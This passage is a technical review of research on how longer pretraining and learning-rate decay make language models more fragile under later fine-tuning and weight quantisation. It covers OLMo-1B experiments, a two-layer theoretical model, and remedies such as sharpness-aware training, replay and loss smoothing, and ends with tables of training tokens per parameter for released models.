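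The fine-tuning learning rate largely determines how far the weights move. If it is too low, the model barely learns the new skill, and if it is too high, the new training overwrites what the model learned in pretraining. For the instruction data, Springer and colleagues tried seven rates between 0.000001 and 0.0002 on every checkpoint and kept whichever gave that checkpoint the best AlpacaEval score. This is fair to each checkpoint and resembles what a developer would do. But they reported the same score they had used to choose the rate, which slightly inflates every checkpoint's result, and they never chose a rate to protect general ability.

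### The reversal in OLMo-1B

After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the OLMo-1B checkpoint pretrained on 3.1 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval and about 2% lower on ARC than the 2.4-trillion-token checkpoint, although the base model had kept improving. Scores on PIQA and HellaSwag dropped similarly. The final checkpoint did about as well as the 1.5-trillion-token one, so the second half of pretraining gave little or no benefit after fine-tuning on this dataset. Longer pretraining also led to worse results after fine-tuning on TULU.

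Springer and colleagues define the inflection point as the number of pretraining tokens at which the modified model starts to get worse. They estimate it at about 2.5 trillion tokens for OLMo-1B. The estimate is imprecise because they had no checkpoint between 2.4 and 3.1 trillion tokens, and only the last checkpoint shows the decline.

Longer pretraining did less harm when models were fine-tuned on images. The image score kept rising, so the final checkpoint was still the best choice for a developer who cared only about images. But general ability suffered, as PIQA scores fell once pretraining passed about 2.5 trillion tokens, and the gap between the base and fine-tuned models grew on ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande.

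Springer and colleagues saw no reversal in OLMo-2-7B up to 3 trillion tokens, and their overview of where the effect occurs lists only OLMo-1B. That fits poorly with their introduction's claim that the effect "emerges consistently across a range of models and tasks". In an earlier abstract, they called the effect fundamental and universal, but neither word appears in the published abstract.

The 7-billion-parameter result is weak evidence on whether larger models are immune. At 3 trillion tokens, OLMo-2-7B had seen about 430 tokens per parameter, while OLMo-1B's fine-tuned scores began to fall only at roughly 2,500. If this ratio determined when the decline starts, a 7-billion-parameter model would reach that point at 17.5 trillion tokens, about 4.5 times as many as the last OLMo-2-7B checkpoint had seen. Amber, with at most 190 tokens per parameter, is even weaker evidence. We can't tell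 from these models whether the ratio does determine when the decline starts, because only OLMo-1B was trained far enough.

### Small models with a full schedule for each run

To separate the effect of more text from that of learning-rate decay, Springer and colleagues also trained their own small models, in sizes they label 15, 30 and 90 million parameters. They trained each size on six amounts of web text, doubling from 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run.

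Most of the reported results are for the 30-million-parameter model, which was trained on 130 to 4,300 tokens per parameter. These ratios are rough because the 30 million is said to exclude the vocabulary table, but the listed width and depth give only about 11 million parameters outside it. The researchers measured general knowledge by perplexity on held-out web text, which changes more smoothly than accuracy in models this weak.

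They began with the simplest possible change to a finished model, which was to add random noise to its weights. They scaled the noise in each layer to the size of that layer's weights before pretraining, so that every model received noise of the same size however long it had trained. Two things happened as pretraining got longer:

- The base model's perplexity fell, as expected.
- The rise in perplexity caused by a given amount of noise grew steadily.

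Springer and colleagues call the second trend progressive sensitivity. At first the base model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, so the noisy model improves too. Later the sensitivity grows faster, and the noisy model gets worse. The noisy model's perplexity therefore follows a U shape as pretraining tokens increase, and the bottom of the U is the inflection point. With more noise, the inflection point comes after fewer tokens, so its position depends on the size of the change.

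They then replaced the noise with fine-tuning on ten small datasets, including grade-school mathematics, Python code and the classification of short texts. To compare models fairly, they used the learning rate to make the changes roughly equal in size. The distance the weights moved was approximately proportional to the learning rate and hardly depended on how long the model had pretrained. At any fixed rate, fine-tuning again raised perplexity on web text more in the models with longer pretraining. At high enough rates, perplexity on web text after fine-tuning followed the same U shape as pretraining got longer, and sometimes perplexity on the new task did too.

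### When a lower fine-tuning rate is enough

A developer doesn't have to use the same rate for every model. If longer pretraining makes a model more fragile, a smaller rate can compensate, provided that the model still learns the new task. The outcome depends on how the best rate for the new task changes as pretraining gets longer:

- If the best rate stays the same, the new skill and general ability both eventually get worse.
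- If it falls slowly, the new skill keeps improving while general ability gets worse.
- If it falls quickly, both keep improving.

The table uses invented numbers to show the effect on general ability. In it, each doubling of pretraining tokens doubles the damage from a given change to the weights, and the damage grows with the square of the fine-tuning rate.

| Pretraining tokens | Loss of base model | After fine-tuning, same rate throughout | Rate 15% lower with each doubling | Rate 30% lower with each doubling |
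|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.00 | 3.02 | 3.02 | 3.02 |
| 2× | 2.90 | 2.94 | 2.93 | 2.92 |
| 4× | 2.84 | 2.92 | 2.88 | 2.86 |
| 8× | 2.80 | 2.96 | 2.86 | 2.82 |
| 16× | 2.78 | 3.10 | 2.87 | 2.80 |

If the rate stays constant, the fine-tuned model is best at four times the original pretraining. If the rate falls by 15% with each doubling of pretraining, the best point moves to eight times, and if it falls by 30%, the model does not start getting worse within the range shown.

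To find out what happens in practice, the researchers tried 27 learning rates on each small model, chose the best by perplexity on a validation set for the new task, and reported results on a separate test set. On four of the six tasks they show, very long pretraining still left the fine-tuned model with higher perplexity on web text. These were grade-school mathematics, Python code, the sentiment of film reviews, and RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Perplexity on the new task also got worse for RTE and for TREC, which sorts questions by type. Neither problem appeared on the sixth task, questions about social situations. TREC fits none of the three patterns in the list, since perplexity got worse on the new task but not on web text.

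A developer can always choose a lower learning rate than the best one for the new task. Springer and colleagues found that this delays the inflection point, but the model then learns the new task less well. After instruction tuning, OLMo-1B's scores on AlpacaEval and the general tests fell together, which suggests that the best learning rate stays about the same as pretraining gets longer. The image results suggest that it falls slowly.

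### A network simple enough to solve exactly

Springer and colleagues also proved that the effect can occur in a much simpler system, a network with two layers. Each layer is a d × d table of weights, and the network's output is the input multiplied by both tables. The network learns to copy a fixed linear rule made up of d independent parts, called features, with strengths σ₁ > σ₂ > … > σ_d. Earlier mathematical work had shown that when such a network starts from very small weights, it learns the features one at a time, strongest first. With longer pretraining, the network therefore learns more features, each weaker than the last.

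Suppose that after pretraining, somebody adds random noise with variance γ² to every weight. Learning feature n has two effects on the loss, which here is the squared error:

1. Before the noise, an unlearned feature contributes σ_n² to the loss. Learning it removes that amount.
2. The network stores the feature as √σ_n in each layer. Noise in one layer passes through the other layer's √σ_n, which adds σ_nγ² to the squared error for each of d random numbers. Since this happens in both layers, the total is 2dγ²σ_n.

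The change in the noisy model's loss is therefore

2dγ²σ_n − σ_n² = (2dγ² − σ_n) × σ_n

Springer and colleagues state this as a lower limit on the change, and it is exact in the idealised version of the network. A feature's benefit shrinks with the square of its strength, but its harm shrinks only in proportion to its strength, so a weak enough feature harms the model more than it helps. The inflection point is the first feature with a strength below 2dγ². Every later feature is weaker, so each one also makes the noisy model worse.

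For example, in a network with d = 4, features of strength 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.2, and noise with variance 0.05, the threshold 2dγ² is 0.4.

| Features learned | Strength of the newest | Loss without noise | Loss with noise | Change with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 5.29 | 5.45 | |
| 1 | 2 | 1.29 | 2.25 | −3.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.29 | 1.65 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 1.60 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.64 | +0.04 |

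Learning the fourth feature makes the original network perfect but the noisy one worse, because it removes 0.04 from the loss and adds 0.08 of damage from noise. Halving the noise would cut its variance to a quarter and lower the threshold to 0.1, so all four features would be worth learning.

The researchers treat fine-tuning in a similar way. The new task has the same features as the original one but at different strengths, τ_n. Fine-tuning moves every learned feature from σ_n to τ_n, and any feature the network never learned stays at zero. On the original task, a learned feature now has an error of (τ_n − σ_n)², and an unlearned one has an error of σ_n². Having learned the feature therefore increases the error on the original task if τ_n is more than twice σ_n. For example, with σ_n = 0.2 and τ_n = 0.5, the error is 0.09 instead of 0.04. Their formal theorem requires a factor of four,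 to leave room for approximation errors.

A penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights reduces the damage. If it stops the feature halfway, at 0.35, the error on the original task is only 0.0225, and learning the feature is worthwhile again. But the error on the new task is also 0.0225, and without the penalty the network could have learned that task perfectly. A lower learning rate has the same trade-off.

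Springer and colleagues describe the harm as inevitable without such a penalty, but their theorem applies only when the new task needs the weak features at several times their old strength. Nobody has shown that instruction tuning a language model requires this. The theory also covers only the loss of old abilities. In this network, longer pretraining always helps with the new task, because fine-tuning can't strengthen a feature that is still at zero. The fall in AlpacaEval scores, the more surprising half of the OLMo-1B result, therefore needs another explanation.

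### How well the result holds up

The main result comes from one pretraining run. Springer and colleagues averaged three fine-tuning runs for each checkpoint, which evens out chance differences in fine-tuning but not in pretraining. The differences between checkpoints are only 2% to 3%, and a 1-billion-parameter model does poorly on these tests.

Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) reproduced the decline in OLMo-1B in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*. They fine-tuned the model's checkpoints on Anthropic-HH and TULU with three random seeds and three learning rates, and ordinary fine-tuning again gave worse results from later checkpoints. The decline disappeared when they switched gradually from pretraining text to instructions. Because they used the same model, their results don't show how common the effect is.

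Other groups have found the growing sensitivity more often than the reversal. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports a similar experiment with Anthropic-HH and five random seeds. With longer pretraining, the fine-tuned models' loss kept falling on new Anthropic-HH conversations but levelled off or rose slightly on a different set of conversations. Their chat quality stayed about the same, whereas Springer and colleagues had found a drop of up to 3%. In direct comparisons, fine-tuned checkpoints from late in pretraining won close to 50% of the time against the fine-tuned final checkpoint. Longer pretraining also made a model's behaviour depend more on which dataset it had been fine-tuned on.

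*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) tests stability rather than quality. The researchers disturbed models slightly during fine-tuning and checked whether they still reached an equivalent solution. When they fine-tuned OLMo checkpoints on grade-school mathematics, longer pretraining sometimes made the outcome less stable. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) found that later checkpoints of several models lose more of their general ability than earlier ones when fine-tuned at high learning rates. They attribute this to the falling learning rate in pretraining rather than to the number of tokens alone.

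The main published objection to the method also concerns the learning rate. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, point out that intermediate checkpoints may perform below their potential after fine-tuning because their learning rate has not finished falling, which makes comparisons between them unfair. If so, the 2.4-trillion-token checkpoint of OLMo-1B was at a disadvantage, which makes its lead over the final one more striking. But if a low learning rate makes a model fragile, as Rofin and colleagues argue, the earlier checkpoint had an advantage unrelated to its having seen less text. The small models don't fully settle this, because a longer run with the same shape of schedule also spends more updates at low learning rates.

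Qi and colleagues avoided intermediate checkpoints by training a separate model, with a complete schedule, for each amount of text. They also studied reinforcement learning, which Springer and colleagues had left to future research. In reinforcement learning, a model tries to solve problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Qi and colleagues pretrained models of 1 billion parameters on 20 to 320 billion tokens, then on another 50 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. They fine-tuned the models on 100,000 worked mathematics problems and finished with reinforcement learning on another 100,000. The table gives accuracy when a model answers each problem 16 times and submits its most common answer.

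| Pretraining tokens | Mathematics, after fine-tuning | Mathematics, after reinforcement learning | Other reasoning, after fine-tuning | Other reasoning, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion | 14.1% | 21.4% | 24.6% | 31.0% |
| 160 billion | 14.2% | 22.5% | 25.6% | 31.6% |
| 320 billion | 16.1% | 25.0% | 24.8% | 29.9% |

Accuracy on mathematics, the subject of the post-training, kept improving. When pretraining doubled from 160 to 320 billion tokens, accuracy on other reasoning problems (code, logic, tables and common sense) fell by 0.8 points after fine-tuning and 1.7 points after reinforcement learning. It did not fall when each model gave only its most likely answer. The declines are small enough that they could be due to chance. If they are real, they begin at a few hundred tokens per parameter, far below the roughly 2,500 at which OLMo-1B's performance after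 fine-tuning began to decline. That would fit the noise experiments, in which the inflection point depended on the size of the change to the model.

A poorly chosen learning rate can also make a model seem to fine-tune badly. *Experiment 950*, a log from the open-model project Marin, describes an 8-billion-parameter model that had good benchmark scores but followed instructions very badly after fine-tuning. The same recipe had worked for OLMo and Llama 3. A much higher learning rate fixed many of the problems, and the team also corrected some conversation-formatting errors. Springer and colleagues searched a wide range of rates, so this probably does not explain their result. But a developer who finds that a heavily pretrained model fine-tunes badly should try other rates before concluding that the pretraining caused the problem.

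These findings don't show that a larger model would have been a better use of the compute, and Qi and colleagues' results suggest the opposite at small budgets. They compared a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 320 billion tokens with a 4-billion-parameter model pretrained on 80 billion, using the same compute. After reinforcement learning, the smaller model scored 25.0% on mathematics against 20.0%, and the two were almost equal on other reasoning, at 29.9% and 29.6%. The larger model had used more compute in total, because its 50 billion tokens of further pretraining took four times as much. With 160 billion tokens, however, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 34.8% on mathematics, well ahead of every smaller model in the table.

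## Why longer pretraining can make models fragile, and what prevents it

Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining made OLMo-1B and several smaller models more sensitive to later changes in their weights. Later work traces much of this sensitivity to the learning rate, which developers cut towards the end of pretraining. A lower rate lets the weights settle where the loss rises steeply on all sides, so fine-tuning the model or rounding its weights does more damage. The amount of text probably matters too, at least in very small models. Several remedies work in experiments, but most of these used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

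### Distance moved and curvature

Suppose fine-tuning shifts a model's weights by some distance in some direction. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, estimate the effect on the loss with a standard second-order approximation:

New loss ≈ old loss + slope × distance + ½ × curvature × distance²

The slope and curvature are those of the loss on pretraining text, in the direction of the move. After long pretraining the slope is close to zero, because training has already followed it downhill. That leaves

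Forgetting ≈ ½ × curvature × distance²

If the weights move a distance of 0.1 and the curvature is 20, the loss rises by 0.1. In a sharper model with a curvature of 60, the same move raises the loss by 0.3. Halving the distance reduces that rise to 0.075, so a moderately lower fine-tuning learning rate can offset a large increase in curvature, if the model still learns the new task.

The weights of a billion-parameter model can change in a vast number of directions, and nobody knows during pretraining which one fine-tuning will take. Researchers therefore summarize the model's sensitivity to weight changes with measures such as the largest curvature of the loss in any direction or the sum of its curvatures along every weight. A method that needs less computation is to add slight random noise to the weights and measure how much the predictions change.

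Watts and colleagues tested the approximation on 60-million-parameter models fine-tuned on computer code. It usually overestimated the loss after fine-tuning. The estimate was close at low fine-tuning rates but much too high at high rates or after long pretraining. For heavily pretrained models, curvature therefore gives a rough upper limit on forgetting but predicts its exact size poorly.

### How a falling learning rate could sharpen a model

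A single weight shows why the learning rate limits curvature. Suppose the weight is x and the loss is ½hx², a valley with curvature h and its minimum at zero. The slope at x is hx, so an update with learning rate η moves the weight to x − ηhx, or (1 − ηh)x. If ηh is greater than 2, each update overshoots the minimum and lands further from it than the last, so the weight leaves the valley. Training can therefore settle only where the curvature is below 2/η, which is 20 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 200 at 0.01.

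In many small networks, curvature rises to about this limit and hovers there, a pattern known as the edge of stability. If language models behave the same way, cutting the learning rate at the end of pretraining lets their curvature rise further. Rofin and colleagues note that this behavior hasn't been proved for language models, since they train on random batches, usually see each text once and use update rules that already adjust for curvature.

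They looked for the pattern in five models with published checkpoints, using the noise method. Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B were the most informative. Their developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and then cut it quickly. In both models, sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and surged when it fell. When the researchers fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints at a fixed high rate, the loss of general ability also jumped at the checkpoints where the pretraining rate fell. They conclude that learning rate decay, more than the number of tokens, causes catastrophic overtraining.

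They concede that this evidence is correlational, and their one attempt at a controlled test did not support it. They continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 updates from a late checkpoint, once at a constant learning rate and once with the learning rate falling to zero over the second half. Sharpness was about the same in both runs and fell slightly. They suspect the run was too short or the switch to a different text mixture disturbed it. It had already taken more than 50 hours on four GPUs, so they stopped there.

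The small models that Springer and colleagues trained also fit this explanation poorly, because their sensitivity grew with the number of training tokens even though every run ended with a learning rate of zero. However, the learning rate decayed over a longer period in runs with more text.

Watts and colleagues separated the two by varying the learning-rate schedule while keeping the text fixed. They trained models of 60 million parameters on 192 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, followed by decays of different lengths. After fine-tuning on code, models with shorter decays had forgotten less for the same loss on the new task. Forgetting was lowest when the decay took up 5% of training, the shortest they tried, while a 20% decay gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning. Higher peak learning rates also reduced forgetting, even when they made the base model worse. The schedule therefore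 affects how fragile a small model is, though other factors may contribute too.

### Pretraining with no decay at all

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) went further in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* and never cut the learning rate. They pretrained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters with this constant rate and with three common decay schedules. In some runs they added mid-training, a shorter stage on selected text between pretraining and fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned every model on instructions, searching for the best fine-tuning learning rate each time.

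The table compares the constant schedule with the best decayed schedule on each measure. Benchmark differences are in percentage points.

| Run | Loss before fine-tuning | Benchmarks before fine-tuning | Benchmarks after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, with mid-training | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8 billion, with mid-training | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
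| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens and 500 billion of mid-training | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

In all six comparisons, the constant schedule gave a worse model before fine-tuning and a better one afterwards. Each gain is small enough to be chance, but six in the same direction are less likely to be. One pair of runs isolates the effect of the final decay especially well, because both used the same 8-billion-parameter model, pretrained at a constant learning rate, and differed only in whether the rate fell during mid-training. The model with the falling rate scored 2.5 points lower after fine-tuning.

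Models trained with learning-rate decay were two to three times as sharp as those trained at a constant rate. Across the schedules for the 1-billion-parameter model, sharper models tended to score lower after fine-tuning (correlation −0.71). With only seven schedules, a correlation that strong would turn up by chance about 7% of the time.

These experiments compare learning-rate schedules at a fixed amount of text. They support the claim that decay hurts performance after fine-tuning, but they don't show whether a constant learning rate would have prevented the decline in OLMo-1B between 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens. Testing that would require several runs of different lengths, each without decay.

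### Training for flatness

Watts and colleagues also tried to reduce sharpness directly, with a method called sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM. Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current weights. SAM lowers the worst loss within a small distance of them. Each update has three steps:

1. Compute the slope of the loss at the current weights and take a small step uphill, to a nearby point where the loss is higher.
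2. Compute the slope again at that point.
3. Return to the original weights and update them with the second slope.

In a flat region the two slopes are almost the same, so SAM behaves like ordinary training, but in a sharp region the second slope is much steeper and pushes the weights away. Computing two slopes roughly doubles the compute needed for training.

The researchers did more than 80 pretraining runs, with models of 20 million to 150 million parameters and 4 billion to 192 billion tokens, and more than 3,500 fine-tuning runs on code, mathematics, instructions and text about music. They fine-tuned each pretrained model at many learning rates and recorded its loss on the new task and on pretraining text. Any model can forget less by learning less, so a fair comparison measures how much each model forgets for a given amount learned.

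SAM reduced forgetting most on code. In models with 60 million parameters pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 for the ordinary model and 0.1 for the SAM model when both reached the same loss on the new task, which is 80% less forgetting. The reduction was smallest on instructions, probably because that text resembles the web pages used in pretraining. SAM's advantage grew with the number of pretraining tokens.

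SAM often left the base model slightly worse, so its benefit might have come only from slowing training down, which would have the same effect as stopping earlier. But when models with equal pretraining loss were compared, those trained with SAM still forgot less. On three of the five datasets, the ordinary models became more fragile once their pretraining loss fell to around 3.43, while the SAM models did not, up to the largest amounts of text tested.

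Fragility grows most while the learning rate falls, so using SAM only in that phase avoids most of its extra compute. In the small models, this recovered much of the benefit with about 10% more compute. The team then tried it on OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They mid-trained one copy on 50 billion tokens with the standard recipe and another on the same text with SAM. The average benchmark score was 43.2 for the standard copy and 42.9 for the SAM one.

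After further training on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems, the SAM copy lost 31% less of its benchmark score. The drop was 22% smaller with a second mathematics dataset and 35% smaller with instructions, but SAM brought no improvement with music text. Storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 lowered the SAM copy's score by 40% less. These results are the best evidence that a developer can make an existing, heavily pretrained model sturdier at modest cost. They come from one model, and the researchers left preference training and reinforcement learning for later work.

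### Remedies during fine-tuning

Most people who fine-tune a model did not pretrain it, so they can change only the fine-tuning. The simplest remedy is a lower learning rate. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion parameters (OLMo, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) at many rates and compared them at equal training loss on the Anthropic-HH conversations. Models fine-tuned at lower rates kept more of their general ability.

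They explain this by looking at single updates. As an update gets larger, the model's internal representations drift in proportion, but the drop in loss on the new task grows more slowly. For example, a small update might lower the loss by 0.10 with one unit of drift, and an update three times as large might lower it by 0.15 with three units. Lowering the loss by 0.30 would then take three small updates with three units of drift in total, or two large updates with six. Sharper checkpoints drifted more at any given learning rate.

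The comparison measured loss only on the fine-tuning examples, so it doesn't show how far a developer can lower the learning rate before the model gets worse at following new instructions. Springer and colleagues had found that very low rates do have this effect.

Patil and colleagues change the objective instead of the rate. Ordinary fine-tuning switches abruptly from pretraining text to instructions. Their method, loss smoothing, minimises a mixture of the two:

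Loss = (1 − a) × loss on pretraining text + a × loss on instructions

The share a rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first part of fine-tuning, so the early updates still have to preserve performance on pretraining text. Without this constraint, they could overwrite useful abilities.

On the OLMo-1B checkpoints, the smoothed models held steady or improved with longer pretraining, and on the Tulu instructions the last checkpoint gave the best result. A simpler variant, which kept a fixed share of pretraining text in the mixture throughout, also reduced the decline seen after ordinary fine-tuning. So even if long pretraining made these checkpoints fragile, it did not make them worse starting points for careful fine-tuning.

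Loss smoothing requires extra compute at the start and the pretraining text or something close to it. Patil and colleagues also tested the method in reinforcement learning, where it often helped, but they used simulated robot control tasks, not language models.

Mixing pretraining data into fine-tuning can even improve performance on the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained models of 150 million parameters on up to 4 billion tokens of web text and 4 million tokens from a target field. Some runs mixed fresh web text into fine-tuning and shortened pretraining to keep the total compute equal. Replay lowered the loss on the target field as much as adding 87% more target text would have for instructions, 49% more for mathematics and 9% more for code.

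Kotha and Liang also tried replay on Llama 3.1 8B. Adding general instruction data to a small set of web-browsing demonstrations raised accuracy by up to 4.5% from a baseline of 32.9%, and adding general web text to 200 million tokens of Basque raised accuracy on Basque questions by up to 2%. Meta has not released its pretraining text, so these gains came from public substitutes, which suggests that the replayed text need not match the original exactly. Replay makes fine-tuning longer. If half the updates use old text, the run takes twice as many updates.

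Kotha and Liang also found that moving directly from pretraining to the target text, with a single learning-rate decay at the very end, made that text 2.8 to 9.9 times as effective as it was in ordinary fine-tuning of a finished model. They therefore urge developers to release checkpoints from before the learning rate falls. Developers who control pretraining can also include some of the post-training data from the start. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that in four training pipelines this helped models keep both their pretrained abilities and what they learned in post-training when they were fine-tuned again.

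### Storing the weights with fewer bits

Quantisation changes a model's weights without training. A 16-bit weight can take about 65,000 values, whereas a 4-bit weight can take only 16, so quantisation rounds each weight to one of the nearest available values. The approximation above applies here too, with the rounding error as the distance moved. Removing one bit doubles the gaps between values, which quadruples the squared distance and so should roughly quadruple the damage.

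*Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) examined how this damage from rounding after training depends on pretraining, using models of 30 million to 220 million parameters trained on 1.5 billion to 26 billion tokens. The rise in loss from rounding grew roughly as a power of training tokens per parameter, and exponentially with the number of bits removed. In some of the smallest models, more pretraining text lowered the loss before rounding but raised the loss after it.

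Their formula adds a fourth term to the Chinchilla formula, and the turning point follows from it. If the damage Q grows as D^γ, then 1% more text lowers the token penalty by about β% of its value and raises Q by about γ% of its value. Extra text stops helping when

β × B / D^β = γ × Q

The constants in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) can help estimate where that point might lie. The paper rounded 20 checkpoints from each of six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, to 2, 3 and 4 bits. The rise in loss fitted 0.017 × D^0.525 / (N^0.226 × b^5.5), where b is the number of bits. Going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies the rise by 4.9, not far from the simple prediction of four.

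The table applies this fit to a 1-billion-parameter model stored in 4 bits. The token penalty uses the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to 240 Chinchilla runs. The two fits come from different models and texts, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

| Training tokens | Token penalty | Damage from rounding | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 100 billion | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
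| 340 billion | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 1 trillion | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 10 trillion | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

By this calculation, the 4-bit model performs best after training on about 340 billion tokens, and a 3-bit version after about 60 billion. Larger models could train for longer. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model could train on 17 trillion tokens before 4-bit rounding raised its loss by 0.2, and a 405-billion-parameter model on nearly 50 trillion.

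The main objection to both studies is again the learning rate. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) argues that the learning rate schedules in these studies produced most of the apparent effect of training on more text. The Pythia checkpoints came from partway through single runs, so the later ones had lower learning rates as well as more text. The study that used them attributes the damage from quantization to the weights hardly changing between late checkpoints, so that rounding moves them further than recent training did. A low learning rate would make the weights change that little.

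Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues rounded hundreds of checkpoints from open models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens, a far larger scale than in any of the fine-tuning experiments. In SmolLM3, the damage from rounding rose early in training, stayed roughly level through about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, and then spiked when the rate fell. In the four OLMo 2 models, which have 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, the damage rose gradually while the learning rate decayed slowly and sharply during the fast final decay.

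They also trained a model of 160 million parameters on up to 100 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, and cut the rate at six points between 12 billion tokens and the end. The damage from 4-bit rounding was similar each time, although the longest run used about eight times as much text as the shortest. When they repeated the experiment of Kumar and colleagues with the original slow decay, damage again grew with the amount of text. With a constant rate followed by a short decay, damage stopped growing in the model of 160 million parameters and grew more slowly in the model of 70 million.

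This is strong evidence that the earlier formulas overstate the effect of text for models trained with a long constant phase. But some effect remained in the smaller model, which had seen more tokens per parameter, and damage also rose slightly during the constant phase. The constants behind the table should therefore not be used to limit pretraining for a new model.

The learning rate at the end of the run doesn't fully explain the damage either. In one comparison, a slow decay from a much higher peak gave a lower loss and less damage than a constant rate with a short decay. Later stages of training also affect the damage. In SmolLM3, training on longer documents reduced the damage from 3-bit rounding, mid-training greatly increased it, and instruction and preference training reduced it again.

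Two of the remedies that Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues tested take little extra compute. The first is to use a higher learning rate. When two learning rates gave a similar loss at full precision, the model trained at the higher one degraded less when its weights were rounded. The second is to average the weights of several checkpoints from the constant-learning-rate phase instead of decaying the rate. The averaged 160-million-parameter model was worse than the models with a decay at full precision but better than all of them at 3 bits. Averaging checkpoints of OLMo-1B also improved on its final checkpoint, both before and after rounding.

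## What the makers of released models did, and what it means for forecasts

Developers who publish their figures have moved far from the compute-optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters. GPT-3 (2020) was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, Chinchilla (2022) on 20 and Llama 3 8B (2024) on about 1,900. An estimate of a released model's training compute that assumes the Chinchilla ratio can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred.

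### The published record

The table gives developers' published figures for dense models, with model sizes rounded. For families with several sizes, it shows a small one and a large one.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.1 |
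| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 1 | February 2023 | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 140 |
| Llama 1 | February 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 22 |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 290 |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 29 |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 210 |
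| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 | September 2024 | 7 billion | up to 18 trillion | up to 2,600 |
| Qwen 2.5 | September 2024 | 72 billion | up to 18 trillion | up to 250 |
| OLMo 2 | November 2024 | 7 billion | 4 trillion | 570 |
| OLMo 2 | March 2025 | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 190 |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 2,000 |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | 27 billion | 14 trillion | 520 |
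| SmolLM3 | July 2025 | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 3,700 |

The number of training tokens per parameter varies more within a model family than from one generation to the next. Meta trained all three Llama 3 sizes on about the same amount of text, so the smallest had 48 times as many tokens per parameter as the largest. Google trained the larger Gemma 3 models on more text, so the number varies only about fourfold across that family.

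Mixture-of-experts models need two ratios, because each token passes through only some of the parameters.

| Model | Released | Active parameters | All parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per parameter, all counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 22 |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 22 billion | 235 billion | up to 36 trillion | up to 1,600 | up to 150 |
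| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 1.04 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 480 | 15 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 40 billion | 744 billion | 28.5 trillion | 710 | 38 |

DeepSeek-V3 looks almost exactly compute-optimal by tokens per total parameter (the last column) and heavily overtrained by tokens per active parameter (the column before it). Neither comparison is reliable, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their rule to dense models and DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. The active count is the right one for training compute, but the parameters that are inactive for a given token still store things the model has learned, so the best number of tokens per active parameter is probably well above 20.

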